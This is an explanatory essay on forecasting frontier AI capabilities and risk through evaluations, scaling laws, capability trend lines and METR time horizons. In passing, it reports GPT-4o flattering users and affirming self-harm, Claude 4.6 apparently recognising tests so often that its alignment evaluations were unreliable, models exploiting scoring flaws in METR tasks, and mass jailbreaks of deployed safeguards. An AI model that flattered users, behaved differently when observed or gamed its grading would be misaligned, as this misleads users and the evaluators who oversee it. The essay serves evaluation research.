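# Forecasting the risk of frontier AI from scaling laws, expert judgement and safety cases

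## What is being forecast, and why testing alone is not enough

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Developers, the governments that regulate them and a growing number of outside researchers try to work out in advance what the next models will be able to do, what harm could follow, and whether the developer should go ahead. Their forecasts are usually about a development path rather than a finished product. A development path is a planned course of work, with a budget for computing power, chosen training methods and a decision about who will get access to the result.

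The resulting model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, software rather than a programmer sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit the patterns in an enormous collection of text, images and other data. Developers measure training in compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, estimate that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The first stage, which uses the most compute, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. At the start of 2026, the computing for one frontier run cost around $500 million.

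Once a model exists, evaluators judge it largely by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics or programming. These scores are convenient but can mislead. A model that solves 90% of the problems in a programming benchmark may still be unable to build a working application. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models further to make them sound warm. The warmer models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND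 report that language models largely drafted under human direction.

A benchmark measures a capability, which is what a model can do, and how well, under stated conditions. A propensity is what the model tends to do. A risk is the probability of a harm combined with its size. For example, a model may have the capability to find a flaw in a bank's software and write code that exploits it, but a propensity to refuse 99 out of 100 requests to do so. Both facts together are not enough to determine the risk, which also depends on how many people try, how many of them could have managed without the model, how fast the bank repairs its software and how much money the software protects. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* with the example of a knife, whose safety on a playground is a different question from its safety in general.

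### Why the test results come too late

One reason testing a finished model is not enough is that the results come too late for some decisions. By then, the developer has already spent the money and made some of the choices that matter most for safety, such as whether to filter the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material before training can protect a model against later malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also leave the model without some useful abilities. A developer who learns only from the final tests that the model can provide too much information about pathogens has learned it too late to filter the data before training.

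Other protections also have long lead times. A company that expects its next model to be worth stealing needs secure buildings and a trustworthy supply of hardware, which would probably take years to put in place. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for download. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them, remove the safeguards and ignore later fixes.

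Some developers look ahead for these reasons. In February 2025, in the document that accompanied Claude 3.7, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass harm. About three months later, in May, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, it could not rule out that the model needed them.

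Even unlimited testing time would not rule out behaviour worse than the tests had found. If evaluators try a thousand prompts and record the worst response, they know that the model can behave at least that badly, but not that it cannot behave worse. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do, so most evaluations lean towards underestimating the danger. The paper grew out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists, developers and officials in May 2026. Its example is GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations missed how strongly this model tended to flatter and agree with its users, and after release it affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. In a public competition, many participants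 attacked the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use and found more than 60,000 successful exploits.

Models that can distinguish a test from ordinary use widen the gap further. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs referred to the possibility of a test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matched its developers' intentions. As partial remedies, evaluators can test a version without trained-in refusals, give the model extra tools, or alter its weights slightly to see what new behaviour appears. Each of these raises the lower bound but does not establish an upper bound.

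### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" in the Safety Report. AI models improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects on society accumulates slowly and major laws take years to pass. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose useless or harmful rules that are then hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, warned that after a sudden leap in capability it might no longer be possible to prevent the harm.

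The severity of the dilemma depends on whether the decision can be reversed. If a company needlessly restricts a model that runs on its own servers, it loses some months of use but can lift the restriction later. Once it publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The case for acting on a forecast is therefore strongest just before an irreversible step, and weaker where the developer can watch what happens and correct course.

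One way to ease the dilemma is to count more than observed harms as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote at the request of California's governor, argue for this by pointing out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. They are right that a prediction can be evidence, but the prediction about the bomb rests on well-tested physics, and they themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. The comparison therefore doesn't show how good predictions about AI are.

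Engineers in other fields have long had to judge the risk of accidents that have not yet happened. They use structured prospective risk analysis, which means systematically working out how a harm could happen and how likely it is before there are any cases to count. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that nuclear safety, cybersecurity and aircraft flight control all use such techniques, and that the techniques were crucial in the debates over smoking and the ozone layer. It adds that they are "not yet widely used" in AI risk assessment.

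### From inputs to a decision

For frontier AI, the analysis is a chain in which each step starts from the previous step's result. A forecaster begins with how much compute, data and money the developer will have, and uses this to estimate what the model will be able to do. From that capability, the forecaster estimates the probability and size of the harm that people could do with the model or that it could cause on its own. The developer then uses these estimates in an argument such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Finally, somebody decides whether to train the model, release it, hold it back, or commit in advance to new safeguards once a model reaches some capability threshold. A mistake about capability therefore carries through to the decision. Forecasts alone also don't determine the decision. Sarma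 and colleagues observe that two people who accept identical forecasts may choose differently, because they want different things, have different options or tolerate different amounts of risk.

The simplest forecast that goes into this chain is a single number. Compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125, which is why Bengio and colleagues project that the largest models of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times more training compute than those at the time of their report. A single number is easy to use but doesn't show its own uncertainty, which can matter a lot over several years. For example, the Safety Report also gives a rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. The central estimate is threefold a year, but the data are consistent with anything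 from twofold to sixfold. Over five years, a threefold annual reduction compounds to a factor of 243, a twofold reduction to 32 and a sixfold reduction to 7,776.

A probability distribution makes uncertainty explicit by giving a probability to every possible outcome. When there are only two outcomes, the probability of one determines the probability of the other. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked a standing panel of experts about the future of AI. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and so a 40% chance that it would not.

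A conditional forecast gives a probability on the assumption that something else is true. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that two years would bring as large an advance as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Their forecast rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. If the two forecasts are consistent, the overall 8% must be at least 18% times the probability of the assumption, so that probability can be at most 0.08 / 0.18, or about 44%.

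Without conditions, a forecast combines very different futures into one figure. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median respondent in each of the five groups expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run baseline. That figure covers both slow and fast AI progress, and the respondents gave separate forecasts for a scenario of rapid progress. For someone making a decision, the most useful forecasts are conditional on what they decide. Sarma and colleagues remark that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance. A developer likewise needs two estimates of harm, one if it releases the model and one if it does not. The superforecasters' 18% is instead conditional on a development in the world that nobody simply chooses.

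### Scoring a forecast

If someone gives an event a 60% chance and it happens, that one outcome doesn't make the forecast right or wrong, so probability forecasts have to be judged as a series. One test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. In an early check at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. It rained in 7% of cases when the stated chance was below 20%, in 29% when it was between 40% and 59%, and in only half when it was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high.

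Calibration alone is a low bar. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The score that now bears Brier's name also rewards telling the days apart. In its usual modern form it is the average, over all forecasts, of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gave 10% to an event that then happened scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who gave it 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.36, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure, so that it ran from 0 to 2.)

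Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, as they could under earlier systems. He used squared error, for which lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and announces f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. Someone who believes 60% and says so can expect a score of 0.24, but announcing certainty to sound decisive would raise it to 0.40.

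The score is much less useful for the catastrophes that worry people most. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster this year at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000. If no disaster happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Both scores look excellent, though the forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, and it would take a very long record to tell which forecaster was more accurate. AI forecasters do not have a long record even for ordinary events, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Brier's colleagues, by contrast, forecast rain for six-hour periods and could find out the same day whether they had been right.

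## Scaling laws: predicting a model's abilities from its training compute

AI developers forecast how well a model will predict text when its training ends, and they can check this forecast promptly. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model receives text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 14%.

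A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute. Developers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the larger model they are planning.

### The formula for loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), and fitted

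L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from finite training. A and B set the size of these two penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

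The team's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out how to adjust it. If the developer uses ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between N and D, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The loss falls to about 1.86, and the typical probability of the right token rises from about 14% to 15.5%.

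The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and found that the published formula fitted them badly. One cause was that the original team rounded the fitted β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that their fitting software had stopped too early. The replication's estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

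| Constants | Model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chinchilla | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Original | Ten times the compute | 1.690 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Revised | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Revised | Ten times the compute | 1.817 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions diverge at larger amounts of compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07 under the original constants and by 0.05 under the revised ones, and the floors differ by 0.13. The original paper also greatly understated its uncertainty. It gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

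That exponent comes from minimising L while holding C fixed. At the best split, the last bit of compute does equal good whether it goes into size or data, which happens when

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

With the revised constants and Chinchilla's numbers, the left side is 0.0283 and the right side is 0.0275, so Chinchilla, at 20 tokens per parameter, was close to the optimum. With the original constants, the optimum would have been about 70. As compute grows, the best N rises in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)), and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio of tokens to parameters proportional to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). When α and β are nearly equal, this second exponent is close to zero, so the ratio hardly changes and an even split is a good rule.

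Developers had earlier followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that loss falls predictably with model size over many orders of magnitude. Kaplan's team recommended spending a tenfold increase in compute on a model 5.5 times larger, with only 1.8 times more data. Many large models of the next two years therefore had hundreds of billions of parameters but only about 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two recommendations partly to how Kaplan's team trained its models. In every run, the team gradually reduced the size of the adjustments to the weights on the same schedule. Partway through such a schedule, the loss is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end at that point. Most of the team's models were also very small.

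Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, so the two can be compared directly. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better across a wide range of tasks, including scoring more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Anyone who forecast from compute in 2021 and assumed the older split between parameters and data would have underestimated what the same compute could produce.

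By 2023 OpenAI had predicted the loss of GPT-4 from much smaller training runs, and developers now routinely plan this way. But when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Hoffmann formula on models left out of the fit, its errors grew as the gap in compute between those models and the fitted ones widened. Compute alone also doesn't determine the loss, because developers often depart on purpose from the best split between parameters and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. With the revised constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla trained on twice the data would have a loss only about 0.005 higher, and each answer would take roughly half as much compute.

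### From loss to abilities

A forecast that the loss will fall from 1.94 to 1.86 doesn't reveal whether the model will be able to find flaws in software. For that, a forecaster has to predict downstream performance, meaning how well the model does on tasks people care about. Benchmark scores can't fall below what guessing would earn or rise above 100%, so the usual choice is an S-shaped curve:

score = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

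Here x is the logarithm of compute, m is the midpoint of the rise and k is its steepness. Suppose the floor is zero, the ceiling is 100% and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten. Four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, could then score about 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%. On a test of 50 questions, the first model would most likely get none right. If a forecaster only has scores from models like the first, all close to zero, many different values of m and k fit those scores equally well.

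Abilities that appear suddenly with scale, which researchers call emergent, are hard to predict. On some tasks, models perform no better than chance up to a certain point and then improve quickly. Prediction is much easier once the improvement has started. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's task performance from models with a thousandth of its compute, but Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the smaller models already did better than chance on those tasks.

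Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from harsh metrics rather than from the models. For example, a test might mark a ten-digit answer to a sum as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, would then get the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per digit it would score 11%, and at 95% it would score 60%. The underlying skill improves steadily in this example, and a metric that gave credit for each correct digit would show that.

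This explains some of the jumps but not all. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a smooth measure, and still found sudden rises on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning. They also point out that the harsh metric is sometimes the one that matters. For example, a program written to break into a bank can fail because of one wrong line. A smooth metric can still give early warning on such a task, but the forecaster has to work out which smooth score corresponds to success.

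Some apparent jumps also result from having too few models. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth rise can easily fall between two of them.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They found that performance followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the loss, on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too noisily to fit, or showed no trend.

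Some of the 61% of tasks may still be predictable. Lourie and colleagues counted S-shaped jumps as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate, but a forecaster with the right data might manage it. It is more troubling that the pattern changed so easily. One research team's models got better and then worse on CommonsenseQA as their loss fell, while another team's models improved smoothly under a different test setup, which varied in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A trend found in one laboratory may therefore not hold in another, so forecasters have to check it each time.

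### Predicting scores from weaker models

Since 2024 researchers have tried several ways round these difficulties. The cheapest is to use models that already exist. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. The families differ greatly in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so a single curve of scores against compute fits badly. But the scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Three underlying measures, which the researchers interpret as general ability, reasoning and programming, account for about 97% of the variation between models. The method has two steps:

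ability = (family's efficiency) × log(compute) + constant

log-odds of error on the target task = weighted sum of abilities + constant

Within a family, the first relationship is close to a straight line. The second is again an S-shaped curve, which all families share. Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and tested it on 30 larger ones. Performance on several supposedly emergent tasks, such as unscrambling words, followed a smooth curve, and their predictions had much lower errors than predictions from compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since, including one with 405 billion parameters. The formulas predicted the new models' performance well on the tasks they had used to illustrate emergence.

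They also predicted GPT-4's score on tests of autonomous work from the scores of weaker models. This was only partly a forecast, because the calculation also used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, which aren't available until the model exists. To forecast a planned model's score, a developer must first predict its general abilities from compute, using earlier models from the same family.

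Another approach estimates the score that a given amount of compute makes attainable, rather than the average score. This is useful for assessing risk because the people most likely to cause harm may use the best version available. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models at a given level of pretraining compute should score below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give scores of 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, and 42% for graduate-level science questions.

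They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On average, the share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points. A fixed line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped, though less than one might expect. The test also covered only levels of compute that occurred in both periods, so it measures whether the curve holds for a few months and gives no evidence about training runs larger than any before. The curves for four of the six benchmarks stayed within 2 points of the target from one period to the next, but the curve for mathematics kept moving upwards.

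Neither approach does much for a task on which every existing model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues deal with this case by fine-tuning small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher loss, that is, at an earlier stage of development, than models that see only a few examples in their instructions. The more examples, the earlier the improvement begins. The researchers fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on varying numbers of examples, D, and fitted the loss at which improvement starts:

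E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict when ordinary models would acquire the ability. They checked these predictions against models from the same family with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss. The method could predict an ability with 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school mathematics problems, 2.3 times less on judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. The largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives roughly ten months of warning and a factor of two about five. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to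 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters.

A more recent method gets further by giving small models part of the answer. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, showed models a portion of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words. With enough help even a very weak model gets some problems right, and its score rises smoothly as the help increases. A unit of help turns out to act much like a fixed increase in scale. The researchers could therefore fit one S-shaped curve to both:

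score ≈ S-curve of (β₁ × log scale + β₂ × help + β₃)

and then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model would do on its own. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Over several model families and harder tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

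A thousandfold difference in compute is far more than the fine-tuning method managed, although the most accurate version needed help from a stronger model. The other versions need only written solutions, which are easy to find for school mathematics but may not exist for a dangerous task that nobody has carried out. Van Adrichem and colleagues also excluded cases where every model in a family scored zero from their main results, so the median error doesn't apply to abilities still beyond the largest model tested.

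A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial steps in someone else's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested models on expert solutions, in practice written by stronger AI models, and recorded how closely the tested models' predictions matched the text at each token. They combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 possible proxy metrics. For each benchmark, they chose the metric that had extrapolated best early in training.

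Their main test followed a single model with 7 billion parameters. From its first 80,000 training steps, they used the proxy to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. On one benchmark, however, the prediction from the proxy was off by 6.9 points, while the prediction from compute was almost exactly right. Forecasting the end of a training run already under way is also easier than forecasting a larger model's performance, and Patel and colleagues leave open whether their curves hold from one model size to the next.

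All of these methods still depend on choosing the right shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Lourie, Hu, Cho and two colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The researchers trained a small neural network on records of other models' training to predict the rest of a series of scores from the first fifth. On 66 tasks its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true future loss. The curves' error was about four times higher on model families unlike those used to fit them than on familiar ones. The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes, and they contained 77.6%. Researchers have reported how well calibrated the forecasts are for few of the other methods, but someone planning safeguards needs to know this as much as the average error.

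### What pretraining compute leaves out

C = 6ND covers only pretraining compute. Developers then post-train the model, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, software grades them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This can greatly raise the model's benchmark scores without changing N, D or C.

How much post-training adds depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that models fresh from pretraining scored close to the best post-trained ones on a benchmark of broad professional knowledge, but far below them in mathematics and in following instructions. Between 2022 and 2026, the attainable score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest competition problems and from 15% to 52% on the knowledge benchmark. Better pretraining contributed to these gains too, but no formula based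 on size or pretraining compute would have predicted them from the early models.

Post-training also makes loss less useful for comparing models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the right result, and a model can get better at that without getting better at predicting text, which is what pretraining rewards. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. A combination of their proxy metrics reached 0.81 on benchmarks that were not used to choose it.

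Using more computation when a model answers has a similar effect. The model can write out its reasoning before answering, or produce several answers and take the most common. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent attempt is right 60% of the time. A majority vote of five attempts is then right 68% of the time, using the same model but five times the computation per question. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. Voting therefore makes the S-shaped curve steeper, which a forecast fitted to single attempts will not account for.

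Forecasters can account for a technique if they have data on weaker models that use it. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves for models that answered school mathematics problems directly, models that reasoned first, and models that also voted over five attempts. From the weaker models' results, they predicted fairly accurately how much each technique would help stronger ones, and the benefit of reasoning first grew markedly with ability. Forecasters have no such data on a method that nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues would detect such a method only after too many new models scored above their curve. Forecasters who rely on pretraining compute therefore have to state what post-training and how much computation per answer they assume, and their forecasts will usually be too low if developers improve the post-training or increase the computation.

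## Extrapolating trends over time

A forecaster can plot the ability of the best models against the date and extend the line. This doesn't require separate assumptions about pretraining, post-training and computation per answer, because the trend already includes every improvement that developers made in that period. The method assumes that improvements will keep arriving at the same overall rate, even if developers run short of chips or start using AI to speed up their own research.

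### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Benchmark scores can't be extrapolated past 100%, so *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) measures models by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the model's working time, which is typically several times shorter than the person's on tasks the model completes.

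According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can check the results. The people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, METR often uses an expert's estimate.

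Next, the model attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and other tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the work, and correct the scores. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR at first put the 50% point at 4 hours 49 minutes and the 80% point at only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, and the same curve would put 95% success at tasks of about two minutes. METR doesn't report horizons for very high success rates. It would need many more short tasks to measure them,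 and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizons themselves, but both fitted much worse. The data can't rule out an S-shaped trend that will level off later, because such a trend looks exponential in its early years.

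If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every T months, then after m months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(m/T)

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will be 4 × 2³ = 32 hours after a year and 256 hours after two. If it doubles every seven months, it will be about 13 hours after a year and 43 hours after two. The horizon reaches a working month, or about 167 hours, after 22 months with the shorter doubling time and 38 months with the longer one. An error in the starting value matters less, because if today's horizon were 8 hours, every later milestone would arrive one doubling time earlier, however far ahead it was.

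The choice of doubling time is therefore critical, and it depends on which years and tasks the forecaster includes. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (compared with 165 on the old set) and 89 days since 2024. With the larger set, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that the fastest pace won't last, and that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute.

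METR's estimates for some leading models are:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

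Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out how wide the last range is. Its ends differ by a factor of 13, which is more than a year's growth at the recent pace. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026 it added an estimate of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

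According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, by October 2026 METR's fit showed models' time horizons doubling every 129 days since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158 days. However, METR's public list had no horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers had also rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate.

Having too few tasks had also been a problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the estimates for the leading models of 2025 depended heavily on 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. Developers could have raised a model's horizon considerably by training it on a few kinds of task in that range.

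### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster who wants a broader measure can combine many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from 41 of them, using a method from Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets one number for its ability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a steepness, s, on the same scale:

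expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Software chooses all these numbers together so that the curves fit the known scores as closely as possible. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but they can still be compared where the tests taken by different models overlap. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new one took only a hard test, and a third took both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard test is, so the old and new models can go on one scale. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so it includes no assumption about the trend.

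The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the difference doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. As a rule of thumb, about five points went with each doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models that METR has measured.

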